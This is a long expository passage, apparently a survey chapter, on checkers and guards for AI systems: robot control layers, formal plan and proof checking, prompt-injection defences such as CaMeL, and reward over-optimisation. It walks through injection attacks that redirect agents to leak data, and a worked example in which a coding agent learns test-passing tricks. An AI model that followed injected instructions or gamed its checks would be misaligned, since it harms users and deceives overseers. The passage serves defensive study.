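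High update rates aren't evidence that the split makes robots more reliable. Physical Intelligence did compare Hi Robot with a single-level policy trained on the same data, and found that Hi Robot followed complicated instructions more accurately. That result supports planning in language before moving, but it provides little evidence about accidents.

Results from the RoboDojo benchmark suggest why both parts are useful. Dong and colleagues report that GPT-6 Astra, controlling a robot directly, completed 31% of open-ended tasks, while DM0.5, the best publicly available fast policy, completed 2%. On tasks that needed precision, Astra completed 4% and DM0.5 almost 17%. These are separate systems, so the figures don't show how well a combination would work.

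Less frequent supervision can work better. In another RoboDojo test that Dong and colleagues describe, a large model reviewed the actions of a fast policy. Reviewing every fourth action instead of every action cut the number of tokens (pieces of text or image data) from 7.66 million to 2.80 million, and the success rate rose.

### A fast part that can refuse

In most two-speed robots, the fast part follows the slow part's instructions. *DynaHarness* (Deng et al., 2026) lets the fast part overrule them. A vision-language model suggests a skill and names the objects involved, but gives no coordinates. Twice a second, a program with fixed rules checks whether the robot can carry out the suggestion. The program can reject it, choose another skill or request a new plan, while a controller moves the robot at 20 steps a second. The learned robot policy, π0.5, is only one of the available skills.

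In one test, the robot had to push a plate to the front of a stove. The program rejected the push because the gripper was too narrow, and had the robot pick up the plate and carry it. The program can also reject a skill that would take too long. For example, some tasks allow 300 steps, and moving one object takes about 230, which leaves too few for a knob turn that typically takes 212.

On 800 new starting positions in simulation, the full system succeeded 75.2% of the time, compared with 17.5% for π0.5 alone. Most of this gain came from hand-written skills for handling objects. In an earlier set of tests, removing seven of these skills cut success from 74.0% to 16.6%. Keeping the skills but removing the program's ability to respond to failures cut it to 63.9%. This 10-point drop better measures what the fast program's authority adds, although it also includes the effect of new plans requested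 after failures.

Deng and colleagues built up these skills over many rounds of testing. Their first version succeeded in only 13.9% of tests, while π0.5 alone succeeded in 17.1%. One later change passed its own test but led to 79 fewer successes on other tasks, so they reversed it. The simulator supplied the exact positions of objects and a signal when a task was complete. A real robot, which had to use camera images, succeeded in seven to nine of ten attempts at each of four tasks.

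### Failures that timing creates

A good plan can become dangerous while the slow layer is computing it. In the Doom games, plans in most versions were based on images typically 9 to 29 seconds old. Many robot simulators pause while the model thinks, which hides this problem. In RT-Safe, a test described by Dong and colleagues, task completion rates did not reveal the harm from the delay. Agents completed 91% of tasks with the simulator paused and 94% with it running, but collisions were 12 times as common in the running simulator, and the share of runs completed without any safety event fell from 19.8% to 0.7%.

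If a decision takes N calls to a model, the delay is roughly

T ≈ N × (model time + tool time + network time).

A faster model reduces T, but the robot still needs something safe to do while it waits. The AESOP system ensures that it has a safe option before calling the slow model. When a quick detector flags something unusual, a controller keeps several escape routes available while the slow model chooses between them. In one set of queries, GPT-4 took almost 19 seconds on average to answer. AESOP reached a safe area in every test scenario, far more often than a planner that ignored the delay. The backup controller in Simplex uses the same idea, but AESOP must keep several manoeuvres available for as long as the slow model takes to answer.

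The fast part may also be unable to do what the slow part advises. Dong and colleagues cite a study in which robots moved only 64% to 72% of the distance a model had specified. SayCan, an early language-model planner for robots, reduced this problem by estimating whether each skill could succeed from the robot's current position. Its planning success was clearly lower without these estimates.

Failures can also go unnoticed between calls. In DynaHarness, failed attempts continued for an average of 173 steps after the last sign of progress, compared with 51 for successful ones. Detecting the problem sooner might not have been enough to prevent these failures. When the researchers replaced the unproductive endings with other actions, 22 attempts that had otherwise failed succeeded, but 14 that had otherwise succeeded failed, a difference that could be due to chance.

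Success can be just as easy to miss. In one task, the robot turned off a stove, but the knob stayed in the right position for only about half a second. With a program that checked once a second and kept no memory of earlier events, the robot succeeded in 25% of attempts, compared with 80% for π0.5 alone, so the added layer had created a new failure. Checking more often and recording the event as soon as it occurred raised success to 95%.

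Confident mistakes are the hardest for a switch rule to catch. If the policy drives towards the bicycle with high confidence, a rule based on confidence doesn't call the slow layer. A rule based on lack of progress doesn't call it either, because the robot is moving steadily towards its goal. A monitor that watches for collisions fires too late. The slow layer can prevent this accident only if some component checks each action before the robot carries it out.

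## Language models that propose plans and programs that check them

A checker can examine each action just before the agent carries it out, or a whole plan before the agent starts. Checking whole plans suits language models, which write plausible plans easily but may include steps that are impossible or don't lead to the goal. *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2024) proposes a general design that uses the language model as a source of guesses and leaves all judgements of correctness to separate programs.

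### The LLM-Modulo loop

The design repeats four steps.

1. The language model reads the problem and writes a plan.
2. A language model translates the plan into whatever format each checker needs.
3. The checkers test the plan. Hard checkers test correctness, such as whether each step is possible. Soft checkers judge things like style, and may themselves be language models.
4. If every hard checker accepts the plan, the system returns it. Otherwise a controller combines the objections into a new prompt, and the model tries again.

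For planning problems, the hard checker needs a formal description of what each action requires and changes. Researchers usually write this in a language called PDDL, and a program called VAL then checks plans against it. According to *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs* (2026), such a program reads each action, tests whether the current state meets the action's requirements, and tests whether the goal holds after the last action.

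Suppose that block C is on block A, and that A and B are on a table. The goal is a tower with A on B and B on C. The agent can move one block at a time, either to the table or onto another block. The block it moves must have nothing on top, and neither may the block it moves it onto. The model proposes:

1. Move B onto C.
2. Move A onto B.

Step 1 is possible, because nothing is on B or C. It leaves B on C and C on A. Step 2 is impossible, because A is now at the bottom of the pile. The checker rejects the plan and reports that step 2 requires A to have nothing on top, but C is on A. The model then proposes:

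1. Move C to the table.
2. Move B onto C.
3. Move A onto B.

Every step is now possible and the final state matches the goal, so the checker accepts the plan. If the plan had lacked its last step, the checker would have rejected it because A would still be on the table, even though the other steps were possible.

VAL is a sound checker, so any plan it accepts is correct according to the formal description, however unreliable the model is. But the loop succeeds only if the model eventually proposes a correct plan. With VAL's feedback, GPT-4-era models solved 82% of block-stacking problems within 15 rounds and 70% of package-delivery problems. They solved only about 10% in Mystery Blocksworld, which is the same block-stacking problem with misleading names, such as an action called "succumb" that requires "pain". The names don't affect VAL's checks, but the models rarely proposed a correct plan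 when they were used.

Kambhampati and colleagues acknowledge that a conventional planning program may use orders of magnitude less computation than this loop on problems it can solve. But the loop can handle problems that nobody has fully expressed in a planner's language, because engineers can add a checker for each requirement they know how to test. In a travel-planning test, the researchers used separate checkers for requirements such as the user's budget. Within ten rounds, the system did about six times as well as earlier methods, although the best of those had scored only 0.7% with GPT-3.5-Turbo.

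People take part at two points. An expert approves the formal description once for each type of problem, perhaps after a language model has drafted it, and the user clarifies the goal of each new problem. Kambhampati and colleagues keep people out of the loop partly to save their time and partly to avoid the Clever Hans effect. The effect is named after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its questioner's unconscious cues. Someone who keeps prompting a model until the plan looks right may also be supplying the answer without realizing it.

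### When the model checks its own work

*Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) found that earlier studies of models reviewing their own answers had reported success because they used the correct answers to decide when the model should stop revising. Many researchers had hoped that this kind of self-review could replace a separate checker, which takes effort to build.

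With the correct answers as a guide, GPT-4's score on a sample of 200 school maths problems rose from 95.5% to 97.5%. Without them, two rounds of self-review lowered it from 95.5% to 89%. On multiple-choice questions about common sense, GPT-3.5's score rose from 76% to 90% with the correct answers as a guide, but fell to 38% after one round of review without them. The rise is partly due to the format, because each time the model is told that its choice is wrong, it has one fewer option left.

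Huang and colleagues also found that some reported gains disappeared in fairer comparisons. Several copies of a model that debated maths problems, producing nine responses per problem, scored 83%, while a majority vote among nine separate responses scored 88%. In a writing task, self-review had seemed to help because the review prompt stated the requirements more clearly than the original prompt. When the original prompt also stated them clearly, the first drafts scored 82% and self-review lowered this to 75%.

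Huang and colleagues point out that using the correct answers is unrealistic, because anyone who has them doesn't need the model. A plan checker avoids this problem because it can verify that a plan is correct without having a correct one in advance.

*On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models* (Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati, 2024) compared GPT-4's checks of its own answers with those of a sound checker. GPT-4 attempted 100 problems of each of four kinds: block stacking, a renamed version of block stacking, the Game of 24 (combining four numbers with basic arithmetic to make 24), and graph colouring (colouring the points of a network so that no two connected points have the same colour). The checking ran for up to 15 rounds per problem.

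| Problem | One answer | GPT-4 as checker | Sound checker, "wrong" only | Sound checker, first error | Sound checker, same prompt each time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 5% | 3% | 36% | 38% | 28% |
| Graph colouring | 16% | 2% | 38% | 37% | 40% |
| Block stacking | 40% | 55% | 60% | 87% | 68% |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 4% | 0% | 10% | 8% | 9% |

Checking its own answers lowered GPT-4's score on three of the four problems, mainly because it rejected correct answers. It rejected 96% of correct colourings and 97% of correct Mystery Blocksworld plans, so the system often discarded a right answer and ended with a wrong one. Its verdicts on colourings were right 72% of the time, but a checker that rejected everything would have been right 76% of the time. Self-checking did help in ordinary block stacking, where GPT-4 rejected 15% of correct plans and accepted 19% of incorrect ones.

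Stechly and colleagues conclude that a sound verdict matters more than detailed feedback, because repeating the same prompt with no feedback kept most of the gain. Block stacking was an exception in their results. Reporting the first error raised the success rate to 87%, compared with 60% for saying only that the plan was wrong. Reporting specific errors helped little with colouring and not at all with Mystery Blocksworld. Such feedback may help when a model can produce roughly the right solution and needs to repair one step.

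### What reasoning models changed

These experiments used models from 2023 and 2024. Developers have since trained models to write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, and their planning results are very different. In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) gave models 360 new problems of eight kinds, each once with ordinary names and once with random strings instead. The models had no tools and no feedback from a checker.

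| | Solved with ordinary names | Solved with random names |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu, the best conventional planner tested | 234 | 234 |

The problems were also much harder. Some of the block-stacking problems have 477 blocks, while those in the set Stechly and colleagues used have at most five. In four of the eight kinds of problem, Gemini recognised the original puzzle despite the random names, so memory may have helped. But in the other four, it solved only seven fewer problems than with the ordinary names.

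This contradicts the first half of the title *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning*. One argument in that paper was that a language model can't be reasoning systematically because it spends the same time on each token however hard the problem is. Reasoning models can spend more time on a hard problem by writing more tokens. Gemini wrote many more tokens for the problems with random names, sometimes reaching its limit of 65,536. Kambhampati and colleagues had found that prompting older models to reason step by step did little for their planning, so the reasoning models' training appears to have mattered as well as the extra text.

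There is still good reason to use a checker. Gemini produced no valid plan for 115 of the 360 problems, and nothing guarantees that a plan it does produce is valid. Corrêa and colleagues ran every plan through VAL and discarded those that failed. Without VAL, a user would need another way to find the invalid plans. The conventional planner also needs far less computation, typically finishing within seconds on one processor core.

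Formal planning tools now help some models much more than others. In *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025), they raised GPT-5-mini's average on a standard set of planning problems from 77% to 92%. GPT-5.4 also improved substantially, but Gemini 3 Flash solved about 97% with or without the tools.

For questions that no program can check, a second model may still be the best checker available. In *ODAR*, Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026) had Claude 4.5 Sonnet review answers from GPT-5.1. On two sets of questions, the review removed 18% of GPT-5.1's errors, which is useful but leaves most of them in place.

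### Simple checks on an agent that looks things up

Many useful checks are much simpler than VAL. In a pilot study reported in *VReAct* (Afoud and Wu, 2026), a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, answered questions by searching 20 paragraphs for four linked facts. Fixed checks, written as ordinary program rules, rejected answers that were empty, had the wrong type or resulted from a tool error. In one set-up, language models also judged the answers that passed these checks.

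| Set-up | Runs | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| No checks | 10 | 0 |
| Planner, no checks | 10 | 0 |
| Fixed checks | 10 | 8 |
| Fixed checks and planner | 10 | 1 |
| Fixed checks, planner and model judges | 7 | 4 |

The fixed checks rejected 24 answers, which led to eight of the nine corrections, without any extra model calls. The judges rejected three answers, which led to one correction. A third of the rejections led to a correction in both cases, so the fixed checks produced more corrections because they rejected more answers. They also ran first, which left fewer errors for the judges to find. A "correction" here means only that the agent changed its answer after a rejection and the checks accepted the new one, which may still have been wrong.

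The study is too small to establish how much the checks help. All 47 runs used the same five questions and the same small model. The second round of runs with fixed checks reproduced the first exactly, so the eight correct answers out of ten amount to four out of five. The agents with checks also had rules that the others lacked, including one that stopped them from repeating a search. The agents without checks never gave a final answer and kept searching until they hit a limit, so that rule alone might explain the difference. Afoud and Wu acknowledge this and plan to test the checks and the rules separately.

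The eight-of-nine figure may also apply only to weak models. In informal trials with larger models, the agents without checks did finish, but sometimes gave fluent answers that the evidence didn't support. A judge rejected some of these answers after they had passed every fixed check. When a judge catches the same error repeatedly, though, engineers can often write a fixed check for it. The one error the judges corrected was a placeholder given as an answer, and a rule to catch it took three lines of code.

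The fixed checks could not detect the errors in one failed example. The agent had to name the son of an Italian navigator who had explored the east coast of the continent where Ignacio Esparza was born. The planner split this into four searches. The first correctly found that Esparza was born in Guadalajara, Mexico. The second looked for a navigator connected with Guadalajara and returned the wrong person. The third should have looked for the explorer of the continent's coast, but the plan put the second search's result, a person, where the continent should have been. That search returned James Cook, and the fourth found nothing.

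The first three results passed every check because each was a name of the expected type that appeared in the paragraphs. The rules tested each result separately, but the mistake was in how the plan connected them.

### Proofs that a computer can check

Mathematical proof is the strongest case for a separate checker. In Lean, a programming language for mathematics, people or AI systems write a statement and a proof, and a small program called the kernel checks every step. As Langley points out in *We have proof automation now* (2026), once the statement is right, it matters only that a proof exists, at least in theory. Proof-writing therefore suits a capable but unreliable model.

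The main obstacle to formal proof used to be labour. Langley cites seL4, an operating-system kernel whose developers spent about ten times as long on the proofs as on design and programming. AI has removed much of that labour. Anthropic's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem runs to 13 million lines of Lean. In November 2026 an AI-written Lean proof settled the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers.

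According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts about 372 mathematics problems on 6 October 2026 and withdrew three the next day. A sign error had invalidated one paper's argument and a construction that the other two depended on. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who use Lean, confirms that none of the three had Lean code, although about 45% of the 722 did.

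This is weak evidence that Lean catches such errors. The three papers shared one mistake, so they count as a single case. If mistakes were equally common in papers with and without code, a single mistake would still have had about a 55% chance of appearing in a paper without code. The way Lean works is a better reason for confidence, because the kernel would have rejected the step with the wrong sign if someone had tried to write out the complete argument in Lean.

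The kernel is a program and can have bugs. AI systems helped people find several in August 2026, including some that could have let a false proof through. Lean now comes with four additional kernels, and a single command checks a proof with all of them, according to *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (2026) by de Moura, Lean's creator. Independently written kernels could still share a mistake, as the programs in Knight and Leveson's experiment did. One of the new kernels, con-leche, therefore comes with a proof that its checking rules cannot lead to a contradiction, provided that standard set theory is consistent. Anthropic's Claude wrote both the kernel and the proof under close human supervision.

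That proof covers con-leche's own code but not the software that compiles and runs it. A second version, written in Rust, reduces the risk from compiler bugs, because the same bug is unlikely to exist in both languages' compilers. Some people feared that an AI system might exploit a kernel bug instead of finding a real proof. Breitner (2026) reports in *Riemann con leche* having seen no system do this without being asked to. Mathematicians used con-leche to recheck the proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

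### Proving the wrong statement

A kernel checks that a proof establishes the formal statement, but it has no way to check that the statement is what the author meant. Xena gives an example based on Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. A natural way to write this in Lean is

for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, if n ≥ 3 then aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ.

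But Lean counts 0 as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. Lean accepts the statement as well-formed but would reject any proof of it.

That mistake gets noticed because nobody can complete the proof. A mistake that makes the statement easier to prove is more dangerous. Suppose the author tries to exclude zero but types "a < 0" instead of "a > 0". No natural number is less than 0, so the statement applies to no numbers and is trivially true. The kernel would accept a proof a few lines long.

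An expert could spot either mistake in a short statement, but some statements depend on many definitions. A formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, needs more than 10,000 lines of code beyond Lean's standard library. The company Axiom has a verified proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists all the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. The theorem's formal statement relies on definitions contained in about 5,600 lines of AI-generated code. Xena's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all of these definitions carefully.

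Xena regards Axiom's proof as by far the strongest evidence that the statement is right. This makes sense for a theorem of this kind, because a wrong definition would probably make the list of groups wrong too, and the theorem would then be false and impossible to prove. But the proof doesn't rule out mistakes that leave the statement true.

The code may also prove a different result from the one in the paper's title. Of 290 theorems in OpenAI's release that came with Lean code, Xena found about 38 whose code doesn't state the main result. One paper claims to prove Lech's conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but its code proves only a corollary. OpenAI hadn't claimed that the code proved the conjecture, but a reader who saw only that the paper came with checked code could easily assume it did.

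### What the checker removes

A sound external checker catches every mistake made in getting from the specification to the answer, however the answer was produced. Such mistakes include an impossible step, a plan that stops short of the goal or a wrong sign in a proof. The remaining mistakes are in the specification or in the translation between ordinary language and formal terms, and the block-stacking example can go wrong in both ways.

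Suppose somebody has glued C to A. Under the formal description, an agent can move any block with nothing on top, so the checker accepts the three-step plan, but the robot fails at the first step. Kambhampati and colleagues acknowledge this limit by describing an accepted plan as "guaranteed correct by its model". If the user asks for a tower with A on B and B on C, but the translation includes only "A on B", the checker would also accept a plan that moves C to the table and A onto B, which builds a tower of only two blocks.

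A sound checker therefore has a miss rate of zero by its own specification but not by the user's standards. If s is the share of bad plans that break the formal specification, its miss rate by the user's standards is

m = 1 − s.

Suppose a travel agent's language model writes 100 bad plans, of which 90 exceed the budget or include an impossible connection. The other ten satisfy every formal rule but take the traveller to the wrong Portland, because the translation recorded the wrong city. The checker blocks 90 and lets ten through, so m, the share of bad plans it misses, is 10%. A better model makes only ten formal errors, but the translation still produces ten wrong cities. The checker now blocks ten bad plans out of 20, and m rises to 50%. The traveller is no safer, because ten bad plans get through in both cases. Once a sound checker is in place, making the model better at satisfying the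 formal rules saves retries, but only a better specification or translation prevents further harm.

Using a language model to write the specification can make these mistakes harder to notice. If the same model drafts the description of the actions and writes the plans, the same wrong assumption may appear in both, and the checker will find no conflict between them. An expert who has to approve the description can catch the mistake, but only by reading closely enough to notice what is missing. This is much less work than checking every plan or every line of a proof, but it is still a lot of work when the definitions run to 5,600 lines.

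## Software agents that keep untrusted text away from the planning model

An agent that reads emails and web pages gives its language model text written by strangers, along with the user's request. If that text contains instructions, such as "forward every message to this address", the model may follow them. This is called prompt injection.

One defence is a classifier trained to recognise injected instructions. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested ten defences on simulated office tasks. With an agent running GPT-4o-mini, a classifier called PIGuard stopped every attack in a fixed set, but 28% of attacks succeeded when the attacker could revise the text after learning which attempts had worked. Other designs limit what the agent can do, whatever the text contains, instead of trying to recognise attacks.

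### Two models and a controller

*The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023) proposes using two language models. A privileged model receives the user's request and can use tools, such as an email program. A quarantined model reads untrusted text but has no tools. An ordinary program, the controller, stores the untrusted text and gives the privileged model only a name for it.

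To summarise an email, for example, the privileged model sends the controller instructions to fetch the message as VAR1, have the quarantined model summarise it as VAR2, and show VAR2 to the user. The privileged model never receives the contents of either variable. The controller can safely send the privileged model an answer from a fixed list, such as "invoice" or "not an invoice", because it can't contain an instruction.

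Willison called this solution "pretty bad". It makes assistants harder to build and less pleasant to use, and one programming mistake that lets untrusted text reach the privileged model would undo the protection.

### How CaMeL handles a request

The two-model pattern prevents injected text from adding actions, but the text can still change the values that planned actions use. CaMeL (Debenedetti and colleagues, Google DeepMind, 2025) adds a check on those values. In an example from Willison's *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (2025), a user asks the agent to send Bob a document he requested at a meeting. The meeting notes contain the document's name and Bob's address.

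1. The privileged model writes a program from the request alone, in a restricted form of Python. The program finds the notes, extracts the name and address, fetches the document and emails it.
2. An interpreter runs the program. For the extraction steps, it passes the notes to the quarantined model, which must return each answer in a set format, such as an email address.
3. The interpreter tags each value with its source and with who may read it. Values computed from other values inherit their tags, so the address is tagged as coming from the notes.
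4. Before each tool call, the interpreter applies a policy to the tags. In this case, the policy allows emails only to recipients the user already trusts. For anyone else, the interpreter asks the user.

Suppose an attacker can edit the notes.

| What the attacker adds | Two-model pattern | CaMeL |
|---|---|---|
| An instruction to forward all emails | Nothing happens, because the plan has no such step | Nothing happens, for the same reason |
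| A false address for Bob | The attacker receives the document | The interpreter asks the user |
| The name of a different document | Bob receives the wrong document | Bob receives the wrong document, unless the policy bars him from reading it |

The policy checks where a value came from but cannot check whether it is correct. Even if the notes correctly give Bob's new address, the interpreter still has to prompt the user.

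The protection also depends on the interpreter tagging values correctly. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, found that inserting an untrusted value into a longer piece of text removed its tag. They also found that a program could reveal whether a bank balance was above some amount without the interpreter detecting it. An attacker can't make the privileged model write such a program, but the model could write one by accident. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) recommends replacing Python with a simpler language designed for security.

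### Fewer attacks, but fewer finished tasks

Researchers usually test these designs on AgentDojo, a set of 97 simulated tasks involving office work, banking, travel and workplace chat. *SecureClaw* (Ma and Schmid, 2026) reports results for all 97. Garby and colleagues reran CaMeL on the 16 banking tasks with GPT-5.2, trying each task three times.

| Tasks | Design | Successful attacks | Tasks completed when not under attack |
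|---|---|---|---|
| All | No defence | 31.5% of 629 | 70% |
| All | SecureClaw | 0.6% of 629 | 61% |
| Banking | CaMeL without policies | 1 of 240 | 67% |
| Banking | CaMeL with policies | 0 of 231 | 38% |
| Banking | RANDORI | 2 of 432 | 75% |

Ma and colleagues found a similar trade-off between security and task completion in AutoDojo. Of the ten defences, CaMeL gave the best protection overall but also reduced task completion the most on four of the five models they tested.

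In the banking tests, separating the models stopped all but one attack even without policies. In about two thirds of the combinations of task and attack, the attack needed an action that the program would never contain. Adding policies stopped the remaining attack but also blocked many legitimate tasks. The size of this loss is uncertain because there were only 16 tasks, though a second model had a similar loss. The policies would probably matter more against an attacker who knew the design and targeted the values.

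Two newer systems, SecureClaw and RANDORI, lost fewer tasks than CaMeL, although the figures for SecureClaw and CaMeL come from different tasks and models. SecureClaw gives the model short summaries of sensitive data, with a reference number for each original. When the model proposes an action, a policy program approves that exact request, and a separate program carries it out only if nothing has changed since. In RANDORI, built by Garby and colleagues, the privileged model first runs its program in a simulated world. While writing the program, before reading any real data, the model can also declare a particular untrusted value acceptable. Without this option, the number of completed tasks fell from 36 to 30 out of 48 with one model and from 31 to 26 with another.

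In tests, stronger models resisted more attacks without a structural defence and lost less performance when given one. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) ran 949 attacks on each of five models in a multi-agent version of AgentDojo. With no structural defence, 36% succeeded against GPT-4.1, 1.5% against Claude Fable 5 and none against GPT-5.5. They caution that GPT-5.5's score may reflect the attacks in the benchmark, since stronger attacks have worked against every frontier model tested. On a separate set of industrial tasks, giving each agent CaMeL lowered the completion rate by an average of 22 percentage points across the five models, but by 13 points for the two strongest.

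### Teams of agents and agents that use a screen

CaMeL's protection can fail when one agent passes work to another. Peters-Gill and colleagues set up three CaMeL agents. One read a database of job applicants, a coordinator summarised the records, and a third sent the summary to a colleague. The coordinator put the summary, including an instruction hidden in the database, into its request to the third agent. That agent's privileged model treated the whole request as coming from its user and added a step that emailed the data to an outsider.

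The researchers' solution, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and data separately, and its interpreter rejects any instruction that includes text returned by a tool. Across the five models, an average of 12.9% of attacks succeeded with no defence, 0.2% when each agent had its own CaMeL, and none with multi-CaMeL. None of these set-ups used policies on values.

Agents that operate a screen are harder to protect because they normally look at a new screenshot before each click. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had the planner write the entire program without seeing the screen, including branches for possible events such as a cookie notice. A separate vision model answered fixed questions about each screenshot, and its answers determined which branch the program followed. These programs averaged about 40 branches, compared with four for AgentDojo tasks.

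Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 109 automatically scored tasks in the OSWorld benchmark without this restriction. When restricted, it solved 28% of those tasks in a single attempt and 57% in at least one of five attempts. The unrestricted agent would probably also fail some of these tasks on a second run, so the true loss is somewhat smaller. The 57% figure is useful only if there is a way to identify the successful attempt.

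An attacker can still influence which branch the program follows, for example by making an advertisement look like a cookie notice, which the program may then click. Foerster and colleagues call this branch steering. They tried checking the screenshot against the page's code and against a second vision model, but neither check reliably prevented it.

### Rules for individual actions

A simpler approach is to leave the agent's design alone and check its actions against written rules. Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, describe a language for such rules. A rule for bank transfers has three main parts:

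- **Trigger:** the agent is about to make a transfer.
- **Check:** the recipient is not a family member.
- **Enforce:** ask the user to approve it.

The software that runs the agent pauses before each action, after each result and at the end of the task, and applies any rule whose trigger and check are both satisfied. A rule can stop the agent, run a predefined action or make the model reconsider. These rules work like the shields described earlier, but nobody has computed whether a permitted action could lead to a state with no safe way out.

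Wang, Poskitt and Sun tested hand-written rules in three settings. In simulated household tasks, the rules stopped a robot from carrying out any of the dangerous instructions. Without them, it carried out up to 79%, depending on the category. The rules lowered its success on safe tasks from 59% to 54%. In eight driving scenarios, the car always complied with the rules. For an agent that writes and runs code, the rules flagged 333 programs, but the researchers judged 58 of them harmless. The rules caught only 3 of 25 programs with flaws that leak information indirectly.

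The researchers wrote these rules from descriptions of the risks in the tests, so the results show that the rules can express and enforce the right restrictions, but not that a developer would think of those restrictions in advance. Rules written by OpenAI's o1 model are a better test, because o1 received examples from only a tenth of the coding and household cases and the researchers tested its rules on the rest. These rules stopped 87% of the risky code and caught 71% of the dangerous household cases. For driving, o1 received no example cases, and its rules prevented violations in five of eight scenarios.

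Progent, a later system, limits an agent to tool calls that fit the user's request and can update its policy during the task. In AutoDojo's tests with GPT-4o-mini, revised attacks succeeded 52% of the time with no defence and 8% with Progent. Progent reduced task completion by at most 7 percentage points. DRIFT also uses rules but adds a language model that judges whether text conflicts with the user's task. Revising the attacks raised their success rate against DRIFT from 2.6% to 6.4%, which suggests that the learned judge is a weak point.

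### What the guarantees leave out

*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) gives machine-checked proofs of what such defences can guarantee. The proofs compare an agent with an imaginary one that has the same plan and restrictions but never obeys untrusted text. The real agent counts as secure if an attacker can't use an injection to learn anything they couldn't also learn from the imaginary agent.

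One defence against injected instructions is to permanently withdraw every tool they could use by the time the agent first reads untrusted text. The theorem behind this defence assumes, among other things, that each injected instruction makes a single tool call. The proofs cover leaks but not other harms, such as deleting a file. Withdrawing tools also limits what the agent can do, since an agent that loses its email tool can't reply to the message it has just read. A system that blocks everything would count as secure, so developers have to measure task completion separately.

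An allowed action can also have the wrong content. In both successful attacks on RANDORI, the user asked the agent to pay whatever a file specified, and the attacker had replaced the file. When the policy had no option to accept untrusted values, it blocked the attack, but it would also have blocked a payment from a genuine file. Tracking where the values came from can't distinguish these cases, because the payment details come from the same file in both.

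This problem is worst when the user leaves the choice of action to the text. In AutoDojo, fixed attacks on GPT-4o-mini with no defence succeeded in 88% of cases for requests such as "do everything on my to-do list", compared with 64% and 43% for two kinds of more specific request. CaMeL's privileged model can't plan such a task properly because it never reads the list. In one of Garby and colleagues' tests without policies, the model wrote a program with a branch for every tool and used the file's contents to select one, which let the attacker select the tool too.

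These designs may therefore reduce task completion more on realistic tasks than AgentDojo results suggest. *AgentDyn* (2026) tested five defences on more open-ended tasks. The undefended GPT-4o agent completed about half of its tasks under attack on both benchmarks. Most of the defended agents did at least as well as that on AgentDojo, but all those using GPT-4o did much worse than the undefended agent on the open-ended tasks.

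Asking the user can resolve cases that a policy can't, but people who receive many requests tend to approve them without reading. Willison warned about this in 2023, and the CaMeL paper lists it as a limitation. Loosening the policy reduces the number of requests but lets more attacks through.

An approval is also safer when it covers the exact message to be sent. Suppose Alice approves a reply to an email, but the software records only that the agent may send one message. Dongol proves that an injected instruction can then use her approval to send private data, after which the software will block the reply she approved. If the approval covers the exact message, the injected call can send only that message. An observer who can time the agent's messages might still learn whether the private data matched Alice's reply, but this is a much smaller leak.

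## What happens when a policy is trained against its checker

A checker's measured miss rate remains reliable as long as the policy stays the same. But developers often train the policy by rewarding it whenever the checker accepts its output, so it learns to produce more outputs like the accepted ones. The checker also accepts some wrong outputs, and the training rewards those too.

Suppose half of a coding agent's drafts are correct. Another 45% contain errors that the unit tests catch, and 5% use a trick, such as returning stored answers to the sample inputs. The tests also reject one correct draft in ten, perhaps because it runs too slowly. After each round, the developers retrain the agent to reproduce its accepted drafts in the proportions in which they occurred.

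| Rounds of training | Right | Wrong, and the tests catch it | Wrong, and the tests miss it | Drafts accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 45% | 5% | 50% |
| 1 | 90% | 0% | 10% | 91% |
| 10 | 78% | 0% | 22% | 92% |
| 22 | 50% | 0% | 50% | 95% |
| 44 | 9% | 0% | 91% | 99% |

The first round cuts wrong drafts from 50% to 10%, but the tests miss all those that remain, so the miss rate rises from 10% to 100%. These tricks always pass, while right drafts pass nine times in ten, so the share of tricks grows with every later round. The acceptance rate rises throughout, and developers who watched only that number would think the agent was still improving.

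If the tests never rejected a correct draft, the share of tricks would stay at 9%. In real training the share can be higher, because the agent may discover new tricks. Expert iteration in board games largely avoided this problem because the rules of the game determined who had won.

### Over-optimising a learned reward

*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) defines over-optimisation as the stage at which raising the checker's score lowers true quality. Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured it in language models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Their checkers were reward models, networks trained to predict which of two answers a person would prefer. Using real people would have required very many judgements, so the researchers used a fixed "gold-standard" reward model instead. They trained other reward models, the proxies, on its preferences. They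 then optimised policies to score well with a proxy and scored the results with the gold-standard model.

The gold-standard score rose at first and then fell. For policies trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards), it followed the curve

R(d) = d(α − β log d).

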